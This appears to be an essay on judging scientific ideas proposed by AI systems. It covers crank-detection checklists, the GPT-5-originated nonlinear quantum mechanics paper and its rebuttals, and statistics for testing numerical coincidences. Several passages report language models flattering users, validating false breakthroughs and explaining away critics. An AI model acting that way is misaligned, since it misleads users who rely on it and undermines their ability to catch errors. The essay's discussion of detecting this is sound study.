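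In *The Demarcation Problem*, Pigliucci gives up the search for conditions that all sciences and only sciences meet. He compares science to the concept of a game, which people learn from examples. Many games have a winner, but solitaire is a game without one. In the same way, he rates fields and ideas on at least two scales, empirical support and theoretical soundness. Particle physics is high on both, string theory is high only on the second, and astrology is low on both.

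A new hypothesis usually has little direct evidence behind it, whether it is good or bad, so the first scale does not separate the two. The second does better because it ranks ideas low if, like astrology, they contradict most of established science. But the tablet proposal contradicts no established science, and the second scale would also have ranked Eddington's derivation, with its elaborate theory, above McKay's unexplained sum.

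Maarten Boudry, who edited the volume with Pigliucci, argues that the border between science and other respectable fields, such as history, matters less than the border between science and its imitations. Hansson's definition of pseudoscience includes a condition about conduct, that its main proponents present it as the most reliable knowledge on its subject. Like Thagard's conditions, this one applies only to ideas that have proponents.

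Hansson's encyclopedia entry also draws a distinction that does apply to new proposals. In environmental policy, he writes, it may be right to take precautions when the evidence of a hazard is valid but insufficient, which differs from acting without any valid evidence. Someone choosing what to test faces a similar choice, because an untested hypothesis can have some valid evidence even though it can't have sufficient evidence. The shared protein provides almost none.

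### Producing a history on request

If a new proposal has no history of revisions, a researcher can try to create one by putting an objection to the system, then check whether the revised claim predicts anything new or only protects the old one. Suppose the objection is that, in existing health records, glaucoma patients who take the tablet for allergies lose their sight as fast as those who don't. The system might respond in any of the following ways.

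| Revised claim | What it newly predicts |
|---|---|
| The tablet works only in susceptible patients | Nothing, since anyone who gets worse may not have been susceptible |
| The tablet works only in patients born in winter | Winter-born patients in the records who take it keep more of their sight |
| The tablet works by blocking the protein, but too little of the drug reaches the eye | Eye drops containing the drug protect sight, and so do other drugs that block the protein and reach the eye |

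The first revision only protects the claim. The other two predict something new, so both pass a simple version of the test, although the limit to winter births is plainly arbitrary. Lakatos saw this difficulty. He allowed that a patched-up series of disconnected theories can predict novel facts, some of which may turn out to be true, but he thought good scientists would still find it unsatisfactory because it has no unifying idea. The third revision is better because it develops the reason the system originally gave. The test therefore has to require a new prediction that comes from the original idea.

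Physicists took years to agree about even one revision of this better kind. In one type of radioactive decay, nuclei emit electrons with varying energies, and some energy seems to disappear. Wolfgang Pauli, the critic of Eddington, suggested that an unseen particle, now called the neutrino, carries it off. The idea looked like a device for saving energy conservation, but it also implied that the electrons' energies have a sharp upper limit, and experiments soon supported this. Yet Paul Dirac mocked the particle in 1936, and Lakatos could find no serious sign that Enrico Fermi's theory, which built on Pauli's idea, had progressed by then. Pauli's idea would have done well on the revision test early on, but that would not have settled the argument.

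With a language model, new predictions are cheap. A system that writes fluently can attach one to almost any claim, so only predictions that someone then checks should count for much. Even then, a persistent system will sometimes succeed by luck. If it makes 20 revisions of a false claim, and an independent check of each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one apparent success is

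$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

The results also depend on who defends the claim. McKay offered no revisions of his equation, and Thompson did the work that made it convincing. A model that tends to agree with its user may drop a good idea at the first objection, while one that rarely concedes may keep defending a bad idea. Laudan considered a related criterion, whether people are willing to revise their beliefs. He called this willingness commendable but doubted that it shows whether the beliefs are well founded.

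One control would help to separate the merit of the claim from the system's skill at defending it. The same system would defend several of the other 60,000 pairings, chosen at random, against the same objection. If those revisions are just as good, the exercise has measured the system's fluency and provides no evidence for the claim about the tablet.

The second is to vary the objection. A tester tells the system in one session that patients on the tablet lost their sight more slowly than others, and in a separate session that they lost it faster. Only the first result agrees with the proposal. If the system presents both as support, its explanations are no more evidence for the tablet than Adler's explanations of the two men were for his theory.

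## Which signs of crank work carry over to machine proposals?

Signs of crank work carry over to machine proposals if they concern the content of the claim. Signs based on how polished the text is have mostly stopped working, and signs in the author's behaviour are evidence about the person using the machine, not the idea. Scientists needed such signs long before language models, because strangers sent them more supposed breakthroughs than they had time to check. Some of these strangers were cranks, people who persistently promote a worthless theory and do not respond to criticism. Unlike most criteria for separating science from pseudoscience, many of these signs apply to a single manuscript as soon as it arrives.

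### Four lists

Martin Gardner, an American science writer, described the typical crank in his 1952 book *In the Name of Science*. Gardner's crank works almost entirely isolated from other researchers. He considers himself a genius and his colleagues fools, believes that they persecute him, and attacks the greatest scientists and the best-established theories. He also tends to write in complex jargon, much of which he invented.

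In a 1953 talk, Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, used the term "pathological science" for the work of honest scientists who fool themselves. One of his examples was N-rays, which the French physicist René Blondlot announced in 1903 and detected by looking for a slight brightening of a faint light. When the American physicist Robert Wood visited the darkened laboratory, he secretly removed a prism that the experiment needed, and the experimenters kept reporting the same results.

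Langmuir listed six signs. The claimed effect stays close to the limit of detection, and its size hardly depends on the strength of its cause. Its discoverers claim great accuracy, offer fantastic theories that contradict experience, and answer criticism with excuses made up on the spot. The share of scientists who support the claim rises to about half and then falls towards zero.

The mathematical physicist John Baez wrote his crackpot index in the 1990s as a half-serious way to score work that claims to revolutionize physics. Authors start with −5 points and gain 5 for each word in capital letters, 10 for each new term they fail to define, 40 for comparing themselves to Galileo, and 50 for claiming a revolutionary theory without giving any concrete, testable predictions.

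In 2008 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published ten signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong, to help decide whether a paper is worth reading. The first is that the authors did not use TeX, the standard typesetting system for mathematics. Aaronson wrote, half in jest, that this alone catches at least 60% of the wrong ones. According to the other nine, the authors:

- misunderstand the question
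- use an approach that would also prove something stronger and perhaps false
- contradict a known impossibility result without mentioning it
- retreat into vague wording by the end
- plunge into technicalities without presenting a new idea
- build on no earlier work
- fill space with standard material
- dwell on practical or philosophical consequences
- use techniques that seem too weak for the problem

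The table sorts some of the items by what a reader has to examine.

| List | Conduct | Surface of the text | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner | Isolation, belief in persecution | Invented jargon | Attacks on the best-established theories |
| Langmuir | Excuses made up on the spot | | Effect near the limit of detection, whatever the strength of the cause |
| Baez | Comparison with Galileo | Capital letters, misspelling "Einstein" | No testable predictions |
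| Aaronson | | No TeX, padding | Argument would also prove something false |

All four lists are based on personal experience, not on measured rates of hits and false alarms, and they can give different results for the same person. Eddington would have passed most of Gardner's list, since he was a leading member of his profession. He would have done worse on Langmuir's, because he claimed an exact value for a constant and changed his derivation when experiments disagreed.

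### When polish comes free

Misspelling Einstein's name, writing words in all capitals and not using TeX are signs of crank work that don't carry over to machine proposals, because a language model gets the spelling and capitalization right and can typeset any argument in TeX. These signs used to work because people who had not learned a field's conventions had usually not learned its content either. Now anyone can get the conventions from a model.

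Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied a related change in 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review). The preprints date from January 2018 to June 2024 and come from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). To detect the use of language models, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and recorded how the wording changed. They then looked for the same differences in later abstracts.

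They measured the complexity of the prose with the Flesch reading-ease score,

$$206.835 - 1.015\times\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\times\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}},$$

and reversed its sign, so that longer sentences and longer words count as more complex. Text with 20-word sentences and 1.5 syllables per word scores about 60 for ease, while text with 30-word sentences and 2 syllables per word scores about 7. As a rough measure of quality, they recorded whether each preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

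More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers written without a model, but a lower chance among papers written with one. This reversal occurred in all three archives and in reviewers' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference in 2024, which received 28,000 referee reports. Promotional language followed the same pattern.

The study doesn't establish that a model's prose makes a paper worse. Authors with weak results may rely on the model more, and heavier use may produce more complex prose. The detector examined only abstracts and probably missed text that authors had edited thoroughly. Preprints from early 2024 had little time to reach a journal, although the result held after the researchers controlled for month and field. The data predate reasoning models and cover the use of models to write prose, not to propose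 ideas. Even so, readers who don't know whether a model helped write a paper can't tell whether complex prose counts for or against it.

Researchers are also posting more polished papers. After their first detected use of a model, authors posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar authors who had not used one. The largest increase, 89% on bioRxiv, was among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, who are less likely to be native English speakers. Readers had probably doubted some of these researchers' sound work because of its awkward English, so losing that sign also does some good.

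Grand claims have become a less useful warning sign because they now appear in much ordinary work. Words such as "unprecedented" and "exceptional" became more common in arXiv abstracts after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, according to an analysis of more than 820,000 abstracts reported in *AI's hyperbole 'making journal abstracts harder to read'* (Times Higher Education, 2025). Text that sounds like a model's is also a weak sign. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated that models had modified up to 22% of computer science papers by September 2024.

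### When the model agrees

Most of Gardner's signs can't apply to a machine, because it doesn't hold grudges or despise colleagues. They can apply to the person who presents its idea, but someone with a false breakthrough from a language model isn't necessarily a crank. Many are sincere people who have been talking to a system that agrees with them.

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax on the forum LessWrong, is a guide for people who believe they have made a breakthrough with a model's help. Typically, the user has published no peer-reviewed research in the area and has discussed the idea with a model at length, or has switched on its memory of earlier conversations. The model has done some of the work, such as writing code or putting the idea into mathematical terms, and has told the user that the breakthrough is important.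 It may also have told them that they are not crazy, or that their scepticism shows the idea is valid.

A user can come to believe a false idea through steps that each seem sensible. The user suggests a connection, and the model develops it in technical language that the user can't check. The user treats the model's approval as an expert's and presents the idea as settled in the next prompt, so the model builds on it. If an outsider criticises the idea, the user shows the criticism to the model, which explains why the critic is wrong. Gardner listed isolation first among his signs of crank work, and colleagues matter largely because they catch mistakes. An agreeable model can feel like a colleague without catching the user's mistakes.

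The guide proposes three checks. In the first, the user gives a written summary of the project to a leading model that has never discussed it, with memory and personalisation turned off. The user asks whether the work is valid, whether it is new and whether the mathematics is correct. The user also mentions that some people do interesting research with models while others only believe they do, and asks which is the case here. The prompt leaves out that the project is the user's own, because models given this information often offer validation instead of criticism. The user should decide how much weight to give the answer before reading it, and should not take a critical answer back to the original model.

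The second step is to state a specific, quantitative hypothesis, publicly register its predictions and the planned analysis, and run an experiment that could prove it false. The user should wait until after the experiment to take the third step, which is to write the shortest, clearest account possible and ask other people for comments.

In a comment on the guide, Charlie Steiner objected that the second check is too strict as a definition of science, because researchers also do useful work by making observations, building equipment or explaining results that others already have. He would ask whether the person knows the state of the art in the field and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. The guide's author largely agreed, but feared that readers who had been fooled would assume any exception applied to them.

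Steiner's question suits theoretical work better, because there may be no experiment to run. The first check takes only minutes, but the guide doesn't report how many false breakthroughs it catches or how many good ideas it rejects. The guide also lists words that often appear in false breakthroughs, including "recursive", "fractal", "quantum" and "coherence". But a user can ask a model to remove them, and a sound paper on quantum mechanics will almost certainly use the word "quantum".

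### Signs in the content

Langmuir's signs about the effect itself don't depend on who reported it. Suppose the AI system that proposed an allergy tablet for glaucoma also found support for the idea in health records. If patients who took one tablet a year seemed to benefit as much as patients who took one a day, that would be a reason for doubt on Langmuir's list. The sign is fallible, since some drugs reach their full effect at a low dose. Real effects can also be hard to detect, like the shift in the stars' positions that Eddington's 1919 expedition set out to measure.

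One of Aaronson's signs, that an argument proves too much, is useful for checking theoretical claims. His example is 3SAT, a logic puzzle that most computer scientists believe no fast method can solve in every case. A supposed proof of this must be wrong if it would work equally well for 2SAT, a simpler version that computers solve quickly. A reader can show that an argument is wrong in this way without finding the faulty line, by applying it to a case where the answer is already known.

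These checks require more knowledge than looking for capital letters, because the reader has to understand the claim well enough to choose a revealing case. A fluent argument can make that harder if the reader focuses on its calculations instead.

### An idea from GPT-5

In 2025 Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, published what he thinks is the first research article in theoretical physics whose main idea came from an AI. Hsu writes in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* that he was testing several models on a 2014 paper of his about nonlinear quantum mechanics when GPT-5 went beyond summarising it and proposed a new way to approach the subject.

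Hsu developed the proposal with a method he calls generate and verify, in which one model produces a step and another checks it. The Decoder reports that he used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max, and added DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 for the final checks. The models also led him on some "wild goose chases", according to the notes for his Manifold podcast episode *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI*. The resulting paper passed peer review at *Physics Letters B*.

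*Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Hsu, 2025) asks whether nonlinear versions of quantum mechanics can be compatible with relativity. An operator called the Hamiltonian governs how quantum states change with time. In standard quantum mechanics it does not depend on the state, which makes the theory linear, so a sum of two possible histories is also a possible history. In the nonlinear versions, which Steven Weinberg studied in 1989, the Hamiltonian does depend on the state.

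Relativity has no universal "now", so there are many equally good ways to cut spacetime into slices that each represent a moment. GPT-5 suggested using the Tomonaga–Schwinger equation, which follows the state as a slice moves forward at one point at a time. Take two points, x and y, that are too far apart for light to get from one to the other. The final state should be the same whether the slice advances first at x or first at y:

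$$\left[\frac{\delta}{\delta\sigma(x)},\frac{\delta}{\delta\sigma(y)}\right]|\Psi\rangle = 0.$$

Here $|\Psi\rangle$ is the state and $\delta/\delta\sigma(x)$ is its rate of change as the slice advances at x. The square brackets stand for the difference that order makes, $[A,B]=AB-BA$. If $H(x)$ is the ordinary Hamiltonian at x and $N_x$ is the part that depends on the state, the condition becomes

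$$[H(x)+N_x,\;H(y)+N_y] + i\hbar\,(\delta_y N_x - \delta_x N_y) = 0,$$

where $\delta_y N_x$ is the change in the extra part at x when the slice advances at y.

Hsu applied this condition to three nonlinear models. In the first, of the kind Weinberg studied, the extra part at each point depends on the average of some quantity at that same point. In the second, it depends on averages at other points in space. In the third, by Kaplan and Rajendran, it depends only on averages at earlier points from which light could have arrived. A referee prompted this third test, according to Manifold.

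The second and third models failed the condition. The first passed, assuming microcausality, which means that operators at x and y give the same result in either order. This result was awkward because physicists had known since 1990 that Weinberg's theory allows signals to travel faster than light. Hsu then argued that nonlinear evolution destroys microcausality, so the first model also fails.

### What the criterion tests

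Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, at first thought the paper was unnecessary. He wrote in the original version of his blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025) that he had no reason to believe it was wrong. He then read the paper more closely, found a more serious problem, and updated the post on 7 December.

Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, compares each of Hsu's models with a linear counterpart. The counterpart replaces the average of a quantity with the operator for that quantity, so the Hamiltonian no longer depends on the state. The table gives the results, which assume microcausality.

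| Type of Hamiltonian | Linear version | Nonlinear version |
|---|---|---|
| Local (each term involves one point) | Passes | Passes |
| Non-local across space | Fails | Fails |
| Non-local, reaching into the past | Fails | Fails |

This test gives different results for local and non-local Hamiltonians, so it checks whether the Hamiltonian is local. A test for nonlinearity would give different results in the two columns.

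The older objection to nonlinear theories, due to Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski, depends on entanglement, which GPT-5's criterion does not involve. Suppose two distant experimenters, Alice and Bob, each hold one particle of an entangled pair. When Alice measures her particle's spin along any axis, Bob's particle then has the opposite spin along that axis. Let Bob's Hamiltonian be $\lambda\langle Z\rangle Z$, where Z is the vertical spin, $\langle Z\rangle$ is its average and λ is a constant. Before Alice measures, up and down are equally likely, so the average is 0 and Bob's Hamiltonian has no effect. If Alice measures vertically and finds "up", Bob's average becomes −1 and his Hamiltonian immediately changes.

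Bob can detect the change if Alice measures along a tilted axis, say at 45° to the vertical. Half of Bob's particles then point partly up and lean to one side, while the other half point partly down and lean to the opposite side. The Hamiltonian turns the two groups about the vertical in opposite directions, so after a quarter turn they all lean the same way. If Bob measures spin in that direction, he gets the same answer about 85% of the time, compared with 50% if Alice had done nothing. With enough pairs, he could tell immediately whether she had measured.

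Hsu's paper cites both Gisin and Polchinski, and its argument about microcausality was supposed to deal with the local model. Lajos Diósi, a Hungarian physicist, identified the mistake in that argument in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (2026). Hsu had reasoned that evolution which depends on the state is not unitary in the usual sense, so nothing guarantees that operators at distant points continue to commute. But for any given starting state, the averages in the Hamiltonian are just numbers that vary with time. The evolution operator U is therefore unitary, meaning that $UU^\dagger = 1$, and

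$$[U^\dagger AU,\;U^\dagger BU] = U^\dagger[A,B]\,U.$$

If A and B commute at the start, the right side is zero, so they still commute later. The local nonlinear model therefore preserves microcausality and passes Hsu's test.

### The verdicts and Hsu's replies

The critics agree that a local nonlinear theory satisfies the condition, but they disagree about what follows. Oppenheim holds that such a theory still violates relativity, because a measurement in one place immediately affects the Hamiltonian in another. Diósi replies that the equations keep the same form for every way of slicing spacetime, and that only causality is lost. In *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?*, Fedida and Kent (2026) describe a nonlinear theory of gravity that they say also avoids faster-than-light signals, because a measurement changes the state only at places that light from it could reach. They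 also write that other physicists have rebutted the claim that nonlinear theories typically violate the condition.

Kajuri is more favourable in *AI's First Physics Paper*. He thinks the central idea is neat and would have been impressed if one of his graduate students had proposed it. Hsu had given GPT-5 a substantial hint by telling it to consider the state of the whole field, but Kajuri thinks the step from there to the new condition was not trivial. He agrees with Oppenheim that the criterion detects non-locality, and thinks it could be useful against theories whose non-locality is hard to spot. He thinks the most important result may be that the Kaplan–Rajendran model fails.

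That result is now in doubt too. Fedida and Kent find that the extra terms in the condition vanish for their own theory, which also depends only on the past, because advancing a slice at y cannot change what happened in the past of x. If the same reasoning applies to the Kaplan–Rajendran model, that model also passes.

Kajuri also raised a problem that Oppenheim had not. In a 1999 paper, Torre and Varadarajan showed that in more than two dimensions the Tomonaga–Schwinger approach fails even for the simplest quantum field, because moving between arbitrary slices does not generally correspond to a unitary operator. Hsu replied that their result concerns large movements of the slice, while his condition needs only tiny ones. Kajuri then consulted Varadarajan, who said the tiny ones are ill-defined too. Hsu suggested that the condition might survive in a theory with a finite number of degrees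 of freedom, and Kajuri found this plausible.

The physics blogger Peter Woit was harsher, calling the paper nonsense in *Theoretical Physics Slop*, though one commenter thought the word too severe. Hsu answered Oppenheim in the comments below *We are in the era of Science Slop*. He pointed out that the Kaplan–Rajendran model fails the new condition, although its inventors believe it escapes the older objection. He suggested that the condition might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought, and argued that the question deserved a closer look because physicists still propose nonlinear theories. But he didn't explain in this reply why linear non-local theories fail the same condition.

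### Which signs would have caught the error?

Gardner's list and Baez's index would have raised little suspicion about Hsu's paper. Hsu is an experienced physicist who has published on the subject before, he writes plainly, and he answered his critics. He also announced that the main idea came from GPT-5, but the paper doesn't mention this, and its acknowledgements say only that he used models "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work".

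Checking for Aaronson's sign about proving too much would have caught the error. The paper presents its condition as a way to find nonlinear theories that conflict with relativity, so the obvious check is whether a linear theory can fail it too. A single substitution produces one that does. The same check reveals another of Aaronson's signs, a misunderstanding of the question. The paper also contained a warning, because the best-known nonlinear theory passed the new condition and Hsu needed a further argument to reach the conclusion he expected.

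Some of Aaronson's other signs are less useful here. The paper cites the important earlier work by Gisin and Polchinski, so a check for missing references would have found nothing, even though the paper never explains what its new condition adds to their result. His sign about vague wording would have missed the faulty step because the wording there gets stronger. The paper first says that microcausality "need not hold" at later times and soon afterwards treats its failure as established. The sign about impossibility results would have drawn attention to Torre and Varadarajan, but their theorem is a separate problem, and it would raise the same question about the work of Diósi and of Fedida and Kent, who also use the Tomonaga–Schwinger equation.

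It is easier to pick the right sign afterwards. The journal's referees missed the error, and so did Oppenheim on his first reading.

Oppenheim asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the paper, and they did no better. None found the error until he pointed them towards it. The first check in the LessWrong guide is similar, and the paper would have passed it. Oppenheim's experiment also suggests why generate and verify failed. If five models each had an independent 50% chance of missing an error, all five would miss it about 3% of the time. But models trained on similar texts are likely to miss the same errors, in which case agreement among five adds little to the opinion of one. Newer models may do better.

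Hsu himself had warned, in a quote published by The Decoder, that experts must take part in such research because other users are likely to produce "large volumes of subtly incorrect output". The physicist Matthew Schwartz came to a similar view after guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in two weeks instead of the usual year. In Anthropic's *Vibe physics*, he describes the model as capable and eager to please, but so sloppy that he needed his own expertise to judge its accuracy.

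Using a model does not distinguish the mistaken paper from its critics, either. Oppenheim used Claude Opus 4.5 to polish his manuscript and simulate a round of peer review. Diósi (2026), in *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics*, thanks an AI assistant for helpful discussions.

GPT-5's proposal turned out to be modestly fruitful. Diósi writes that his disagreement with Hsu's argument led him to the result in that second paper. Physicists can describe quantum mechanics by letting states change over time and keeping operators fixed, or the reverse. Diósi proved that the two descriptions remain equivalent in nonlinear theories where the Hamiltonian depends on averages, contrary to a common belief. Fedida and Kent checked their theory of gravity against a version of the condition that includes the extra terms for dependence on the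 state. A reader could have used Aaronson's signs to find the error in Hsu's paper, but not to predict that other physicists would learn something from correcting it.

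## How can a striking match be tested against coincidence?

Researchers can test a striking match against coincidence by comparing its precision with the number of other patterns someone could have noticed. A formula that agrees with a measurement to one part in a million is no surprise if its discoverer tried a million formulas. The same is true when a machine runs the search, but a machine can try far more formulas, and its user may never see the ones that failed.

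### How many matches to expect by chance

Suppose a physicist has measured a constant and wants a formula that gives its value. We can write each formula as a string of b bits, or choices between 0 and 1, so there are at most $2^b$ formulas. One that has nothing to do with the constant still has about one chance in ten of getting each digit right, so it matches d decimal digits with a probability of about $10^{-d}$. The number of matches to expect by chance is therefore

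$$E \approx 2^b \times 10^{-d}.$$

A formula of five symbols, each chosen from a set of 16, takes 20 bits to specify, so there are about a million possible formulas. The table gives the expected number of chance matches for formulas of this length and two longer lengths.

| Length of formula | 3 digits | 6 digits | 12 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1,000 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| 30 bits | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
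| 40 bits | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

The estimate assumes that the formulas' values are spread fairly evenly over the range where the constant lies. If many values cluster near the constant, chance matches are more common. Different formulas can also give the same value, as 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 do. This doesn't change the average number of matches, but it bunches them together, so the chance of finding any match is lower.

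Searchers often undercount b, which has to cover every result they would have accepted. Someone who would have accepted a formula for any of 30 constants has 30 times as many chances of a match, which adds about 5 bits. If the formula contains an adjustable number, each digit the searcher chose adds more bits. Only digits that measurement has confirmed should count toward d.

The estimate can also be read as a comparison of lengths. A decimal digit holds $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits, so taking logarithms gives

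$$\log_2 E \approx b - 3.32\,d.$$

A match beats chance only if the formula is a shorter description than the digits it reproduces. In statistics, the same rule is called a correction for multiple comparisons. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect, and the Bonferroni correction multiplies it by the number of tests. The p-value for a single formula is about $10^{-d}$, and multiplying it by $2^b$, the number of formulas, gives E.

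### Good's rules for numerology

Nobody knows how many formulas a physicist considered and dropped, so b has to be judged from the formula itself. The statistician I. J. Good worked out a way to do this. In *A Quantal Hypothesis for Hadrons and the Judging of Physical Numerology*, Good (1990) uses "numerology" to mean any numerical formula that nobody has explained, without intending it as an insult. He asks whether the formula agreed with measurements when it was published, whether it agrees with them now, and whether its accuracy has improved since publication. He also asks how many digits it gets right, how complex it is, how probable it was before anyone compared it with the data, whether it is likely to survive future experiments, and whether it belongs to a set of similar formulas.

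Good combines some of the answers into a score, the number of correct digits minus the complexity. To measure complexity, he ranked numbers and operations by how readily they turn up in physics, using counts from two articles and his own judgement. The number 2 ranks first and π ninth. The item with rank r gets a probability of $2/[(r+1)(r+2)]$.

Good's best case comes from a very short 1951 paper in which Lenz pointed out that the proton's mass divided by the electron's is close to $6\pi^5 = 1836.118$. The ranks of 6, π, raising to a power, and 5 give a combined probability of 1 in 5.8 million. Good then allows for the need for any candidate to be near 1,836, and for a few other choices, which raises the probability to about 1 in 6,300, a complexity of 3.8 in powers of ten. The formula is correct to one part in 50,000, or 4.7 digits, so its score is 4.7 − 3.8 = 0.9.

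This score is the negative base-10 logarithm of the chance-match estimate E, so a score of 0.9 corresponds to an E of $10^{-0.9}$, or about 0.13. Good scored seven published formulas for this ratio, and only Lenz's came out above zero. Eddington's got −3.5, and two of Good's own got −4.4 and −0.6. Good thought that Lenz's formula had been better than an even bet when it appeared, but its result is 900 standard errors away from the value he used for comparison, 1836.1527.

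Good also misjudged a formula he liked. It set the difference between the neutron and proton masses, divided by the proton mass, equal to 136/720 times the fine-structure constant. This missed the measured value by 4.4 standard errors, so he substituted a slightly larger version of the constant, which reduced the gap to less than one standard error. He put the prior probability of the revised formula between 1 in 36,000 and 1 in 1,800, partly because Eddington had thought 136 was fundamental. The data multiplied the odds by 83,000, to between 2 and 46 to 1 in its favour. Later measurements, which are more than ten times as precise, differ from the formula by more than ten standard errors.

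An inexact formula can still point to something real. Good's example is Prout's theory that atomic weights are whole numbers. In a list of 49 atomic weights, 27 are within 0.1 of a whole number, compared with about 10 expected by chance. The theory was false as stated, but the excess needed an explanation.

### Balmer, Titius–Bode and Koide

In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, published a formula for the wavelengths of hydrogen's four visible spectral lines:

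$$\lambda = 364.56 \text{ nm} \times \frac{n^2}{n^2-4}, \qquad n = 3, 4, 5, 6.$$

If we use one line to fix the constant, the formula gives the other three to between four and five digits each, or about 14 digits in total. Even if we allow 30 bits for specifying Balmer's formula, the expected number of chance matches is about 0.00001. The formula also did well on Good's other questions. It fitted further hydrogen lines that Balmer had not used, and replacing the 4 (which is 2²) with other squares gives other series of lines. Niels Bohr explained the formula in 1913 with his model of the atom.

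The Titius–Bode law, from the eighteenth century, gives the planets' distances from the Sun in units of the Earth's distance:

$$a = 0.4 + 0.3\times 2^n.$$

Setting n to 0, 1, 2, 4 and 5 gives 0.7, 1.0, 1.6, 5.2 and 10.0. The actual distances of Venus, Earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn are 0.72, 1.00, 1.52, 5.20 and 9.5. Most of these matches are accurate to little more than one digit, and the law had a lot of freedom to fit six planets. It used three chosen numbers, an empty place at 2.8 and a special rule that gives Mercury only the 0.4 term.

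The law's early record on new data was better. Uranus, discovered in 1781, is at 19.2, where the law gives 19.6, and in 1801 astronomers found the dwarf planet Ceres at 2.77, close to the empty place. But Neptune, discovered later, is at 30.1, where the law gives 38.8. Planets whose orbits are too close together disturb each other, so any long-lived system will have roughly proportional gaps. This makes the law's partial success less surprising. Good groups the law with Prout's theory among ideas that are probably wrong but might suggest something better.

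The Koide formula is harder to judge. It relates the masses of the electron and its two heavier relatives, the muon and the tau:

$$\frac{m_\tau+m_\mu+m_e}{\bigl(\sqrt{m_\tau}+\sqrt{m_\mu}+\sqrt{m_e}\bigr)^2} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

The left side would be 1/3 if the masses were equal, and it approaches 1 if one mass is much larger than the others, so 2/3 is exactly halfway. Yoshio Koide noticed the relation in 1981 (Kleppe, 2025, *Quark mass matrices inspired by a numerical relation*). Given the other two masses, the formula gives a tau mass of 1,776.97 MeV (a unit of particle mass). The measured value in the early 1980s was about 1,784, roughly two standard errors above the prediction. In 1992 an experiment in Beijing lowered it to about 1,777. *Charged-Lepton Koide Geometry from a Green-Dressed Compact Family Cycle* (2026) gives the current value as 1,776.93 ± 0.09, less than half a standard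 error from the prediction.

The formula matches to about four or five digits, depending on which quantity is compared. *New Physics Search at the CEPC* (2025), a survey of what a proposed collider could find, puts the agreement of the ratio with 2/3 at about one part in 100,000, or five digits. But a 1% change in the tau's mass changes the ratio by only 0.15%, so the tau's mass itself matches to only about four digits. The number of rival formulas is just as uncertain. If Koide would have been equally struck by any of ten algebraic forms, with ten choices of power, twenty simple fractions and five sets of particles, there are 10,000 formulas, and E is 0.1 for a five-digit match but 1 for a four-digit match. *A minimization theorem for the Koide ratio and its Standard Model calibration* (2026) gives no overall significance for the match, because any estimate depends strongly on what one assumes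 about the masses beforehand.

The later measurements are better evidence because Koide could not have chosen his formula to fit them. If the tau's true mass was equally likely to be anywhere within 10 MeV of the old value, it had about a 1 in 100 chance of falling within 0.1 MeV of his prediction. Even this figure makes the match look stronger than it is, because physicists forget the formulas that new data contradicted.

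There are two further reasons for doubt. First, a particle's mass, as it appears in the equations, depends on the energy at which physicists evaluate it. *Effective flavor interaction for the charged-lepton mass hierarchy and the Koide relation* (2026) notes that at the energy of the Z boson, a heavy particle often used as a reference point, the ratio is about 0.6679 instead of 0.6667. So a theory that produces exactly 2/3 in its basic equations must also explain why later corrections don't spoil the match. Second, the formula has no convincing counterparts for other groups of particles. *A minimization theorem for the Koide ratio* adds the charm quark to the three particles and gets 0.4000025, very close to 2/5. But this requires one definition of mass for the quark and another for the rest, and other standard choices for the quark change the result by 0.1% to 1%.

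Physicists keep working on the formula anyway. Kleppe accepts that it may be pure coincidence but uses it as inspiration for a model of quark masses. *A Catalog of Lepton Mass Textures from Koide and Alikhanov Relations* (2026) lists mathematical structures that satisfy the formula exactly and reproduce the measured masses.

### Large datasets and a million suspects

A large enough dataset contains patterns whether or not anyone looks for them. Bartel van der Waerden's theorem gives a small example. If you colour each of the numbers from 1 to 9 red or blue, there will always be three equally spaced numbers of the same colour. You can avoid this if you colour only the numbers from 1 to 8. To guarantee four equally spaced numbers of the same colour, the list has to go up to 35, and to guarantee six, up to 1,132.

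Calude and Longo (2016) apply this kind of mathematics to databases in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*. They prove that very large databases must contain arbitrary correlations, which arise from the amount of data and not from what it describes. The same correlations appear in randomly generated databases, and they conclude that most correlations are spurious. They hold that data mining can enrich the scientific method but not replace it.

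Their theorem guarantees that some pattern exists, but it doesn't show that any particular pattern is spurious. For a given dataset, counting the comparisons is more useful. A thousand unrelated variables form 499,500 pairs, and about 25,000 of these will have a p-value below 0.05. Collecting more cases makes the chance correlations weaker but doesn't reduce the number that pass the test. To remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, a pair needs a p-value below about one in ten million.

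The same arithmetic applies before anyone runs a test. In *Privileging The Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky and Vladimir_Nesov imagine detectives with almost no clues to a murder in a town of a million people. One detective suggests considering Mortimer Q. Snodgrass, who could be guilty, but has no reason to name him instead of anyone else. Picking one person out of a million takes about 20 bits of evidence. A witness's description that fits one person in a thousand supplies 10 bits and still leaves about a thousand suspects.

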